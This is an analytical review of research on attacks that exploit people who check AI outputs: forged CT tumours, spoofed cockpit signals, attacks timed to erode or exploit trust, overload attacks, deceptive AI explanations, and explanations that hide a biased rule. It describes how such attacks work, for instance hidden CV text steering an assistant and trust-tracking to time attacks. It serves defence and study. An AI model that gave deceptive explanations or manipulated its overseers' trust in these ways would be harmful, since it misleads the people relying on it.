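The radiologists found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added tumours, and the model found it in all 30 scans. The radiologists judged that about a third of the fake cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. When the researchers had removed the cancers, the radiologists missed them in 81 of 90 readings, according to the results table. The paper's text gives the removal attack a higher success rate, 95.8%, and does not explain the difference. On the untouched scans the radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings,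 so a lack of skill does not explain their errors on the altered ones.

One radiologist noticed some noise near one removed tumour, but nobody reported anything else abnormal. If the hospital had used the model first and asked a radiologist to confirm its diagnosis, the radiologist would have recognised almost none of the added cancers as fake, because the radiologist and the model failed on the same scans.

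The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 new scans. The attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 70% for added cancers, but only from 95.8% to 90% for removed ones. A suspicious radiologist can examine an added tumour, but a removed one leaves what looks like ordinary tissue. One of the three radiologists had also noticed a pattern that revealed several of the fakes.

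Forewarning helped less than the 70% suggests. The radiologists were right 61% of the time when judging whether a cancer was fake and 39% when judging whether someone had removed one, while guessing would give about 50% on either. They also doubted genuine findings and had little confidence in their answers, so the researchers think a radiologist who suspected tampering might choose not to report it. All of these figures are rough because there were only five scans of each kind.

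Cruder forgeries were much easier to catch. The researchers used a simple program to paste real tumours into ten healthy scans, then asked one of the radiologists to distinguish these from ten genuine cancer scans. The radiologist identified all ten fakes but also called three of the genuine scans fake, and took about two hours. The pasted tumours had mismatched noise and cut across the surrounding airways. An expert can find traces like these when they exist, but this defence weakens as forgeries improve, and image generators have improved a great deal since 2019.

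### Showing radiologists what the fakes look like

Forewarning may help radiologists a little, and showing them examples might help more. Zhou and colleagues tested this with mammograms, using a generator that added or removed cancerous tissue. A diagnostic model misclassified the altered images in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly.

Five breast imaging specialists labelled each of 436 mammograms, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They then studied 100 examples that showed the original, the altered version and the difference between them side by side. Afterwards, they judged 440 new images.

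| Reader (years of experience) | Altered images identified, before and after | Genuine images recognised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |
| Average | 46% → 49% | 83% → 78% |

The averages, calculated here from the individual scores, show hardly any benefit. Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 caught more fakes but rejected even more genuine images, which suggests the examples made her more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. Reader 5, the least experienced, caught far fewer fakes than before. The researchers are more optimistic and think better teaching could work. It might, since these readers received only pictures, with no explanation and nobody to ask.

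Spending longer did not make up for a lack of skill. Before the lesson, Reader 4 averaged seven seconds per image and had the best results, while Reader 5 averaged almost 19 seconds and had the worst. Experience did not predict success either, since the reader with 14 years in the field caught the fewest fakes.

Even Reader 4 would struggle in an ordinary clinic, where altered images are presumably rare. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, this reader would have a 70% chance of catching it but would also question about 50 genuine ones.

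The task also differed from clinical practice because the readers judged whether images were authentic instead of making a diagnosis. They saw the images at reduced resolution, without medical notes or earlier mammograms. Zhou and colleagues point out that such records would probably expose an attacker who replaced the original with an entirely generated image. The records would be less decisive against a single added tumour, because a real tumour can also appear where last year's image showed nothing.

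A biopsy would show whether the patient has cancer, because it examines tissue and does not depend on the scan. If an attack adds a cancer to the scan, the patient will have further tests, and one of them will probably expose the mistake, although only after a frightening wait and perhaps an unnecessary procedure. A removed cancer leads to no further tests, so in the harm formula, the chance that nobody reverses the mistake is much higher when the false result is reassuring.

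A second scan is less independent than a biopsy. If it travels over the same compromised network, the attacker can alter it too, and *CT-GAN* says its method could simulate a tumour growing between visits. The paper recommends having the scanner add a digital signature, a code that lets the viewing software detect any later change to the file. The standard format for medical images already allowed this in 2019, but *CT-GAN* reports no observed use of it in a hospital imaging system.

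### Pilots with false instruments

Someone who sees only an output has to check it against other evidence. Airline pilots are unusually well placed to do this because they have several instruments, a window, a controller on the radio and years of training in handling faults. Two simulator experiments tested what pilots do when an attacker feeds false signals to their instruments. The evidence is indirect, because none of these instruments was a machine learning system.

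In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) put 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 through three attacks. One attack imitated the radio signal that guides an aircraft to the runway. The false signal kept the aircraft about 107 metres too high and led it towards the far end of the runway, where there might not be enough room to stop.

All 30 pilots realised something was wrong. Four corrected their course by eye and landed, and the other 26 abandoned the approach. Most of those 26 then chose another way to land, such as by satellite navigation or by eye. The pilots knew the study was about cyber-attacks, which probably made them more alert than usual, but their results were still far better than any in HAT-Lab.

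Independent evidence has to arrive while there is still time to act on it. The pilots noticed the problem largely because of a row of lights beside the runway, which shows whether they are too high or too low and which the attacker could not control. Many pilots said that everything had seemed fine until the lights came into view. On average they abandoned the approach at 930 feet, a little over a minute before touchdown, and they pointed out that they would have had less time in bad weather.

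In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) gave pilots a more ambiguous problem. As the aircraft approached a radio beacon near Munich, the needle that points to the beacon swung round eight nautical miles early, as if the aircraft had already passed over it. The correct response was to keep going and turn later. Pilots could have checked by tuning in other beacons or descending below the clouds.

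Ten pilots flew with the false signal and eleven without it. Each pilot flew once with no warning and once after a controller warned them that a cyber-attack might have compromised the aircraft's systems. The controller did not say which systems and allowed no questions.

| | Turned correctly without a warning | Turned correctly with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| False signal | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Normal signal | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

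The warning seems to have helped three pilots who were under attack and confused three who were not. With numbers this small, that could be chance, and the warning had no statistically significant effect on the pilots' decisions. The false signal did have a significant effect, even though the pilots who faced it had far more flying experience on average than the other pilots. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a vague warning, which gives people a reason to doubt their instruments but no evidence about which one is wrong.

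Pilots who doubted their instruments also spent less time watching the basic flying ones, such as speed and altitude. Pilots with a normal signal and no warning spent about 60% of their looking time on these instruments. This fell to 39% when they received a false warning, and to 35% for pilots who faced the attack without a warning.

The other two attacks by Smith and colleagues produced false alarms. In one, the collision avoidance system reported aircraft that did not exist and issued orders to climb or descend. Most pilots worked out that the alerts were false, for instance because they came too often or because the controller could not see the other aircraft. But pilots must follow such orders within seconds, and they obeyed an average of 4.5 of them before turning the system down. By the end, 15 of the 30 had set it to report traffic without giving orders, and 11 had switched it off.

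The third attack set off an alarm telling pilots to pull up because the ground was too close. Twenty pilots abandoned their first landing. Eleven of them switched the alarm off before trying again, and a twelfth did so later. Most of the twelve said they were sure enough of their position to do without it, which was reasonable over flat country in good weather but would have been much riskier in the mountains.

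None of the pilots who answered the question said they would trust the ground alarm again later in the flight. For the collision system, 4 said they would and 22 said they would not. Neither experiment followed the false alerts with a genuine one, so neither measured how many pilots would have ignored one. Pilots who had switched a system off would not have received a genuine alert from it.

An attacker can therefore benefit from a false output even when people recognise it as false. The pilots had their own evidence that the sky was empty, but they still made unnecessary emergency manoeuvres and then gave up a system that prevents collisions. Three of them instead kept obeying the alerts to the end, even though they believed the alerts were false, because they thought it too dangerous to turn the system down.

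## How does trust in a model change what an attack can achieve?

Some attackers want people to keep trusting a system, and others want people to give up on a good one, as the pilots did with their collision alerts. An applicant who hides text in his CV wants the manager to accept a wrong output, which is more likely the more she trusts the assistant. A smuggler who would rather face a tired customs officer than a good scanner wants the officer to stop relying on the scanner, so he needs the officer to see it fail.

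Telling everyone to trust models less would hinder the applicant and help the smuggler. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) gives some idea of the trade-off. In its experiment, doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, saw a simulated AI's suggestion, and could then change their diagnosis. After each case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

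When the AI disagreed with a doctor's first diagnosis, doctors who trusted it less accepted fewer of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. Doctors switched to a wrong answer from the AI 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. They rejected a correct answer 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise. These are correlations, because the researchers did not control how much each doctor trusted the AI. The AI's errors were also random, not caused by an attack.

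Distrust of a model's confidence scores can also spread to the model as a whole. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who got help noticing that an AI's stated confidence was too high or too low lost trust in its overall abilities and used it less.

### Wrong about an easy bird

*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested which errors most reduce people's trust in an accurate model. The 225 participants, recruited online, sorted photographs of birds into nine groups, such as sparrows and gulls, with help from an image model that was 96% accurate. For each photograph, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and then gave a final one. They were not told the correct answer during this procedure.

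The first 16 photographs included five that the researchers had altered to make the model name the wrong bird. They picked the five at random for some participants, and for others they picked birds that people tend to be sure about. They identified those birds by asking 179 other people to classify birds without help and treating agreement as a sign of confidence. The researchers also varied the wrong answer, which was either a random species or the one that the software rated least similar to the bird in the picture.

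Participants then saw ten more photographs, without attacks, of birds that people often disagreed about, so the model's help was useful. The model got all ten right, which meant that every answer that departed from it was a mistake. Participants who had seen it fail on easy birds followed it less often than those who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031), so the choice of targets affected people's accuracy even after the attacks had stopped. Their stated trust was also lower, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The attacker's choice of wrong species made no clear difference, perhaps because software and people disagree about which birds look alike.

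These effects are small. The choice of targets explained about 2% of the variation in how much participants relied on the model (η² = 0.021) and 1.5% of the variation in trust. Suppose you pick one person from each group at random. The one who saw the model fail on easy birds will have relied on it less about 58% of the time, when no effect at all would give 50%. (This conversion assumes equal groups and bell-shaped scores.)

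The result on reliance is also fragile. When Lu and colleagues counted only the photographs where a participant's first answer differed from the model's, they found no significant difference. This measure is arguably better, because a participant who can identify the birds will agree with a correct model without relying on it. The experiment also had no group without attacks, so it compares two ways of choosing targets but can't show how much the five errors reduced reliance in total.

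The idea behind it is still plausible. In earlier work, two of the researchers found that people judge a model by whether it agrees with them on questions they feel sure about. *When AI Persuades* (2026), an experiment with manipulated explanations, is also consistent with this. When people judged from what they already knew, their average trust was 4.47 under attack and 5.76 without it. The gap was much smaller when they judged from the explanation.

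A person learns to distrust a model when she sees it make errors on easy cases, but on hard cases she may adopt its errors as her own answer. The smuggler would therefore target easy cases to make her distrust the model, while the applicant would target hard ones to get a wrong answer accepted. A defence that protects only the easy cases would not stop the applicant.

### Estimating trust from behaviour

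Nobody can observe trust directly, and few people would fill in a questionnaire after every decision. Lu and colleagues instead estimate a person's level of trust from their actions, using an input-output hidden Markov model in which trust is a hidden state with a small number of levels.

In their version, a person's chance of moving from one level to another depends on whether she feels confident about the case and whether an attack has altered the model's output. Her chance of accepting the model's recommendation depends on the same two things and on her current level. The software learns these chances from records of people accepting and rejecting recommendations.

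After each case, an observer updates the estimate by allowing for how the case may have shifted her trust and then taking account of what she did:

*new estimate for a trust level ∝ chance that she is now at that level × chance that someone at that level would do what she did*

(The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The estimates for all levels must add up to 100%.)

In an invented example, trust is either high or low, and an observer is 80% sure that a hiring manager has high trust in her AI assistant. The assistant then ranks an obviously hopeless candidate first. Errors like that move half of all high-trust people to low trust, so the observer's estimate falls to 40%. The next case is an ordinary one that does not shift anyone's trust. In such cases, people with high trust accept the recommendation 90% of the time, and people with low trust accept it 40% of the time. The observer's estimate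 therefore rises to 60% if the manager accepts the recommendation and falls to 10% if she rejects it.

Lu and colleagues used such estimates to decide when an attacker should act, weighing the likely loss of reliance against the drawbacks of another attack, such as the risk of exposure. When those drawbacks were moderate, this method did better than attacking every time, never, at random, or whenever people were likely to feel confident. But the study tested the timing method only on simulated people. In the main version, the software generated their behaviour from the same type of model that the attacker used to interpret it, so the attacker's theory of human behaviour was guaranteed to be correct. In a second version, the researchers invented two types of user, one sceptical and one willing to rely on AI, and the method again did best.

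A defender could make the same estimates. If an employee appears to accept everything, the software could prompt her to check the next output against another source. If she has started rejecting good outputs, it could show her the results of a recent audit. The defender has an advantage because a company sees every click its employees make. The method assumes that the attacker sees them too, but an applicant who hides text in a CV never learns what the manager did with earlier rankings.

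The defender is also at a serious disadvantage, because using the model requires knowing which outputs the attacker altered, and only the attacker knows that. If the defender knew, she could block those outputs without considering trust.

Lu and colleagues suggest making the model more robust on cases where people feel confident, or planting decoys there to detect attackers. This makes sense against an attacker who wants people to abandon the model. Fan and colleagues suggest making checks less predictable, for example by having a car compare its map with its camera at random moments. They also want to keep behavioural data private. That seems wise, because a record of when each employee stops checking would be valuable to an attacker.

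### Attacks that undermine themselves

Fan and colleagues describe changes in reliance with a simpler rule. Each case produces a score that combines how well the model performed with features of the task, namely the person's confidence, the risk, the complexity and the time pressure. The person's reliance is then a weighted average of the old value and the new score:

*reliance now = α × reliance before + (1 − α) × latest score*

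A high α means that people change their minds slowly. A person follows the model on the next case if her reliance is at or above a threshold, and otherwise decides for herself. In the main simulations, α was 0.8, the threshold was 0.7 and reliance started at 0.8.

The table below applies the rule with these settings. For simplicity, it leaves out the task's features and uses invented scores of 0.9 for a correct output and 0.1 for an obviously wrong one.

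| Reliance after case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on case 1 only | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Errors on cases 1 and 2 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

After a single error, the person decides the next case herself and then goes back to following the model. If the model makes two errors in a row, the second has no direct effect because she is already deciding for herself, but it keeps her from following the model for three more cases. Fan and colleagues call this a self-limiting loop. An attacker who wants people to accept wrong outputs loses influence by attacking too often.

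In the researchers' simulation of ten tasks, damage was greatest with two attacks and levelled off or fell with more. This result follows from a rule they wrote themselves, and they acknowledge that real reliance varies far more between people and situations than the rule allows.

The rule gives good and bad experiences the same weight, which is particularly doubtful because Fan and colleagues cite research showing that bad experiences affect trust more. If people are slow to trust the model again after an error, frequent attacks would be even less effective at getting wrong outputs accepted, and more effective at getting people to abandon the model.

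The simulation also makes abandoning the model look harmless, because the simulated person is right 90% of the time and the model 80%. Over nine cases without an attack, the person makes an average of 0.9 mistakes alone and 1.8 by following the model, so an attack that makes her stop using the model leaves her making fewer mistakes. Fan and colleagues find that people who demand more before relying on a model are safer from attack, which is to be expected if those people are usually the better judges.

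Now suppose that the person is right 70% of the time and the model 95%. Over nine cases, she would average 2.7 mistakes alone and 0.45 by following the model. An attack that scares her off the model for all nine therefore causes more than two extra mistakes, while one that gets her to accept a single wrong output causes one. Fan and colleagues say that their assumption about who is more accurate won't hold everywhere, and they vary both figures. But they still measure success by the number of wrong decisions on a short run of tasks, and don't count losing a useful model as a separate harm. They also assume that an attack never fools the person's own judgement, but it can, as it did with the radiologists who saw tumours that weren't there.

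Experiments would be better than simulations, but there are few to draw on. Fan and colleagues found only nine papers on the human side of attacks, with none from 2021 or the part of 2025 they covered. They started with a list of preprints on attacks against machine learning, which may leave out relevant work from researchers who study how people use computers. Many researchers on the list mention people, as a search for words such as "trust" and "behavior" left 5,719 papers. Software then compared the abstracts with descriptions of six human-related topics, and a manual check produced the final nine.

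### Too many unclear cases

Many systems handle clear cases automatically and send unclear ones to a person. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could exploit this arrangement. In a dual denial of decision attack, the attacker alters inputs to make the model uncertain, though not necessarily wrong. The system then sends its staff so many cases that they can no longer give each one proper attention.

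The idea extends sponge attacks, which use inputs designed to waste a model's computing power. One such attack increased the response time of Microsoft's translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. A company can usually add computers quickly when demand rises, but trained staff are much harder to add.

Tag and colleagues give the example of automated passport gates. If an attacker made the gates' results uncertain for large numbers of travellers, border officers would have to check them by hand and leave other posts uncovered. In another example, applications for emergency loans after a disaster contain words that make the software's risk estimates uncertain. Staff spend their time on these applications while people who urgently need money wait.

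An attack that increases referrals leaves officers less time for each one. In an invented example, 10,000 travellers use the gates each day, the gates refer 2% of them to an officer, and five officers work eight hours each. The officers have 12 minutes per referral. If an attack raises the referral rate to 10%, they have 2.4 minutes.

Overloading officers could help either kind of attacker. Officers in a hurry may wave through someone they should have stopped, or they may decide the gates are useless and stop using them. Tag and colleagues expect both problems and cite research in which performance declined significantly on demanding tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes. But they ran no experiment and leave open how vulnerable real teams are.

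One suggestion is to use sensors to monitor employees' workload, attention and stress. Another is to mix in cases with known answers to check whether people are still performing well. These test cases seem more useful, since they measure the work itself and nobody has to wear a sensor. A sudden rise in unclear cases is also a warning sign, and an organisation can count those without monitoring anyone.

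Tag and colleagues propose reducing interruptions or letting the AI give more support when staff are overloaded. More AI support is risky because an attack on that same AI may have caused the overload. It would make sense only if independent evidence showed that the AI's outputs were still reliable.

### Interfaces that respond to trust

Several researchers have built interfaces that respond when someone trusts a system too much or too little. They designed these interfaces for ordinary errors, so the evidence about attacks is indirect.

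In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants inspected a road for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone judge the image or judge it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time until a storm began, when its accuracy fell to 50%. People who judged the images themselves during the storm were right about 86% of the time. A gauge on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout.

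The software flagged overreliance when a participant chose the drone although she would probably have done better herself, and had made the same mistake at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Four groups then received different cues, and a fifth received none.

| Cue | Images people judged themselves, good weather | Images people judged themselves, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
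| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Message: "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Warning sign, sound or cartoon face | 11–20% | 37–42% | 62–65% |

The gauge alone barely changed what people did, even with thunder in the background. The message changed their choices a great deal, and it significantly improved a measure of how well they and the drone together distinguished potholes from clear road. The share of correct results did not differ to a statistically significant degree across the five groups. The results exclude 78 of the 194 participants, who flew the drone off course and ran out of time.

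This system could respond during the storm because the researchers had set the drone's reliability themselves and given the software that information. During an attack, the model's reliability may fall without any visible change in conditions, for example when someone triggers a backdoor. The software would then still treat the model as reliable and would not interrupt a person relying on it.

Later work tries to time cues more carefully, partly because constantly watching reliability information adds to people's workload, as *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) criticises Okamura and Yamada's method for counting only how often a person makes the wrong choice. Someone who has watched a drone fail in fog will probably distrust it more in fog than in sunshine. The paper's system, Pred-RC,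 predicts reliance from what the person has seen so far, including which tasks the AI failed.

Srinivasan and Thomason asked people how much they trusted the AI. The interface showed reasons why the AI's answer might be right when trust fell below 5 out of 10, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust rose above 8. Across their experiments with doctors and with lay people answering science questions, these explanations reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones) by up to 38%. In a separate test, a ten-second pause before people could answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message saying "The AI is thinking..." did not help when trust was low.

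The researchers then tested five ways of estimating trust from the record of each session instead of the questionnaire, such as using the AI's accuracy on the last five questions. None scored above 0.5 at detecting either high or low trust on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. This doesn't rule out the hidden-state approach, since Lu and colleagues want to predict whether people will accept an output, which is what matters for harm, rather than how much they trust it. But the successful interface depended on people reporting their trust after every question and being told the right answer each time, and a manager making a hiring decision may never get that feedback.

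An attacker could also exploit such an interface. Suppose the hiring manager sees a hopeless candidate at the top of the ranking, her trust drops to 3, and the interface gives her reasons to accept the next ranking. If another applicant has manipulated that ranking too, the interface is weakening a justified suspicion. A pause when trust is high is much safer, because at worst it wastes ten seconds. Encouragement when trust is low should come with independent evidence, such as a recent check of the assistant's rankings by someone who read the CVs.

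None of these studies shows that a trust model reduces harm under attack. Lu and colleagues attacked a model that real people were using, but they tested their trust model only on simulated people and used it to help the attacker. The studies by Okamura and Yamada and by Srinivasan and Thomason helped real people, but against errors that no attacker had chosen. A proper test would randomly give people either an ordinary interface or one that adapts to their trust, and expose both groups to attackers who know how the adaptive one works. It would also count the correct outputs that people reject.

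## Do explanations and confidence scores protect people or mislead them?

Srinivasan and Thomason's interface gave people reasons why an AI's answer might be right or wrong. Other products add a confidence score or a list of sources. The case for explanations is that they let people spot faulty reasoning. A hiring manager who sees only a ranking has very little to check. If the AI's explanation is that it ranked a candidate first for his ten years in IT support, she can open the CV, see that he has two, and reject the recommendation.

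An explanation or confidence score protects the person relying on it only if the attacker cannot control it and the person can check it. Suppose an attacker hides text in a CV instructing an AI assistant to praise the candidate's "exceptional leadership potential". The attacker then controls both the ranking and the reason given for it, and nothing in the CV could disprove that reason. A language model's explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

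### A good reason for a wrong answer

An adversarial explanation attack changes how a model explains its answer, but not the answer itself, so that people accept the answer even when it is wrong. The wrong answer must come from another source, such as an ordinary mistake or a second attack. An attacker could change the explanation by editing the instructions that set its style, training the model on poisoned examples, or rewriting the text before the user sees it. In the harm formula, the attack raises the chance that the person acts on the output.

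*When AI Persuades*, published in February 2026, introduced the term and tested the idea on 205 people, recruited from a US university and from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions in random order, on subjects from medicine to law. The AI answered 10 correctly, with valid explanations, and 30 incorrectly, with explanations arguing for the wrong answers. Participants rated their trust from 1 (none) to 7 (complete) and picked a reason for the rating.

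A language model, Llama 3.3, wrote the explanations, and the researchers discarded the least convincing ones. They varied the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout. In a sample question, the AI wrongly answers that the epiglottis moves upward to keep food out of the larynx, when it actually folds down during swallowing. The explanation compares the epiglottis to a "smart lid" and cites a well-known physiology textbook with its ISBN.

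The researchers measure the attack's success with the trust miscalibration gap:

*gap = average trust in a wrong answer with a manipulated explanation − average trust in the correct answer with a valid explanation*

The gap is people's trust in the wrong answer minus their trust in the right one. If they could tell the two apart, it would be well below zero. At zero they trust both equally, and above zero they trust the wrong answer more.

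| Reason given for the rating | Share of ratings (wrong / correct answers) | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% / 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Prior knowledge | 19.9% / 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Attitude to AI | 14.4% / 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |
| All ratings | 100% / 100% | about 4.4 | about 4.8 | −0.37 |

(Fewer than 1% of ratings had another reason. The averages in the last row are calculated from the other figures.)

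When participants judged by the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones.

People trusted wrong answers far less than correct ones on easy questions, but slightly more on hard questions. They also trusted wrong answers more than correct ones in medicine and business, but less in mathematics, history and law.

People tended to trust wrong answers most when the explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy generally earned less trust. The exact ranking of styles deserves little weight, because the four features allow 126 combinations and each received only about 45 ratings of wrong answers on average.

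### What the near-tie shows

The small difference between 4.53 and 4.59 doesn't prove that a persuasive explanation cancels out people's ability to spot errors, because the answer and the explanation always changed together in the experiment. Nobody saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much trust the explanation added.

The near-tie also applies only to participants who chose to cite the explanation as their reason. In an invented example, 100 people see a wrong answer. Twenty know it is wrong, rate it 2 and cite their own knowledge, while the other 80 can't tell, rate it 4.5 and cite the explanation. Another 100 people see the correct answer. Of these, 25 recognise it, rate it 6 and cite their own knowledge, while the other 75 rate it 4.5 and cite the explanation. The gap among those who cited the explanation is zero, even though people as a whole trusted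 the correct answer almost 0.9 points more. The explanations deceived nobody in this example. The gap is zero because the people who could tell whether the answer was right gave a different reason and so were left out of the comparison.

A statistically insignificant difference does not prove equality, but any difference here is probably small. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 points in favour of the wrong answers to 0.18 points in favour of the correct ones, on a seven-point scale.

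The wording of the survey is a bigger problem. In the sample question, participants rate their trust in the explanation, but the researchers interpret that rating as willingness to rely on the answer. A participant could find an explanation well argued and still choose a different answer. The option for citing the explanation also covered both "convincing" and "not convincing", so the people who chose it include some who rejected an explanation because it was bad.

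Participants never had to act on an answer, so their ratings can't be used to estimate the chance in the harm formula. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than people would tolerate at work. Average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session, so participants may have become warier than they would be with a mostly reliable system.

Even allowing for these objections, the explanations failed to expose faulty reasoning. People said they were judging by the explanation in about two thirds of the ratings, and trust was almost no higher with valid explanations than with invalid ones.

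The gap between trust in correct answers and trust in wrong ones can also be misleading on its own. Participants who began the study with strong trust in AI had one of the largest gaps (5.78 against 4.61), so by this measure they were good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. But they also trusted wrong answers more than other groups did, which is why *When AI Persuades* counts them among the most vulnerable. An attacker needs people to trust the wrong answer enough to act on it, however much they trust correct answers.

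Here, people with a bachelor's or master's degree lowered their trust in wrong answers by almost 0.6 points, compared with about 0.2 for those with less education. In HAT-Lab, by contrast, people with postgraduate degrees noticed less. One possible reason for the difference is that the questions here came from a benchmark of mostly academic knowledge, so people with degrees could already know the answers. A degree would help less with a hidden line in a job advert.

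### Does the explanation add anything to the answer?

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared AI verdicts on news headlines with and without explanations. In the experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI gave its verdict and participants could revise their rating. 
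For 289 participants, the verdict was only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while the other 300 also got an explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Most of the damage therefore came from the verdict alone, so removing explanations from a manipulated system would only partly reduce it.

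Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible. Another possibility is that the rating scale left more room for deceptive explanations to change ratings. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. The researchers also did not preregister the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations.

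People did resist some bad arguments. The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive healthcare, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a different name and a stop in Raleigh, which would not make the headline true even if the tour existed. When deceptive explanations for false headlines were logically invalid, people believed the headlines 0.35 points less than when the explanations were valid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

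The researchers conclude that teaching logic could help. It would probably help against careless arguments, but an attacker can write a valid argument from a false premise, and logic won't expose the error unless people can also check the premise.

People who rated their knowledge of a topic highly believed false headlines slightly more when a deceptive explanation came with them. This seems to conflict with *When AI Persuades*, where people who cited their own knowledge did best. However, these participants apparently rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, and a fluent explanation can make a reader feel knowledgeable. Scores on a short test of reflective thinking made no significant difference, with or without explanations.

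GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's, wrote all the explanations, and the researchers filtered them for quality. A 2024 preprint of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, also covers trivia and has 1,192 participants in total. The trivia results need some caution because one of the preprint's examples counts "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement. Flight recorders are bright orange, as the supposedly deceptive explanation stated.

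### An accurate explanation that hides the reason

Some explanations describe how a model behaves in general, so that an organisation can decide whether to use it. In this case, the attacker could be the company that built the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in *How do I fool you?* how such a company could give an explanation that hides an unacceptable rule but still describes the model's outputs accurately.

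Their method exploits correlations. Suppose a model refuses bail to everyone in one ethnic group, and everyone in that group lives in a district where nobody else lives. An explanation that the model refuses bail to people from that district would predict every decision correctly without mentioning ethnicity. An explanation's fidelity is the share of the model's decisions it reproduces. Here fidelity is 100%, but the explanation still hides what the buyer most needs to know. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even without a perfect correlation, as long as the forbidden facts can be inferred well enough from the permitted ones.

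They then built a model to predict which defendants would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, which the 47 law students they surveyed had overwhelmingly said it should ignore. It did not use past jail terms or missed court dates, the two facts the students most wanted it to use. In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, all with a fidelity of 97% to 99%. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

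| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation with only the facts students wanted | Left out | Included | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to dismiss. The students also knew that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but this did not keep them from being misled.

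The other six students could question the model through a tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. One of them trusted the model. Six people is a small sample, but the result makes sense, because an explanation that leaves out race misleads people only if they don't ask about race. The tool helps only if its answers are accurate. If the vendor controls it, the buyer needs to run her own tests on the model, such as changing a defendant's race to see whether the prediction changes. That test would miss a model that uses district as a proxy for race, so she would also need to compare results across racial groups.

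### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from maze experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people accept wrong outputs partly because they weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, often unconsciously, and find that checking isn't worth it.

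On this view, many earlier studies found no benefit because their explanations saved no work. To check an AI's explanation of a reading comprehension answer, a person has to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question herself. An explanation should help when the task is hard but checking the explanation is easy.

The researchers tested this with a simulated AI that suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. It was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route crossed a wall.

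In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted route made no notable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. Solving a maze that large takes a long time, whereas checking whether the highlighted route crosses a wall is much quicker. Later studies found that people relied less on wrong suggestions when explanations were easier to check. For example, a highlighted line is easier to follow than a list of directions such as "left, up, right, up". Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

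This seems to contradict *When AI Persuades*, in which wrong answers did best on hard questions. Both results make sense if hard tasks make people rely more on the explanation, whether it helps or misleads them. In the maze, the explanation exposed the error because people could see the walls and the AI had no control over them. In the multiple-choice questions, readers without medical knowledge had nothing on the page to check the explanation against.

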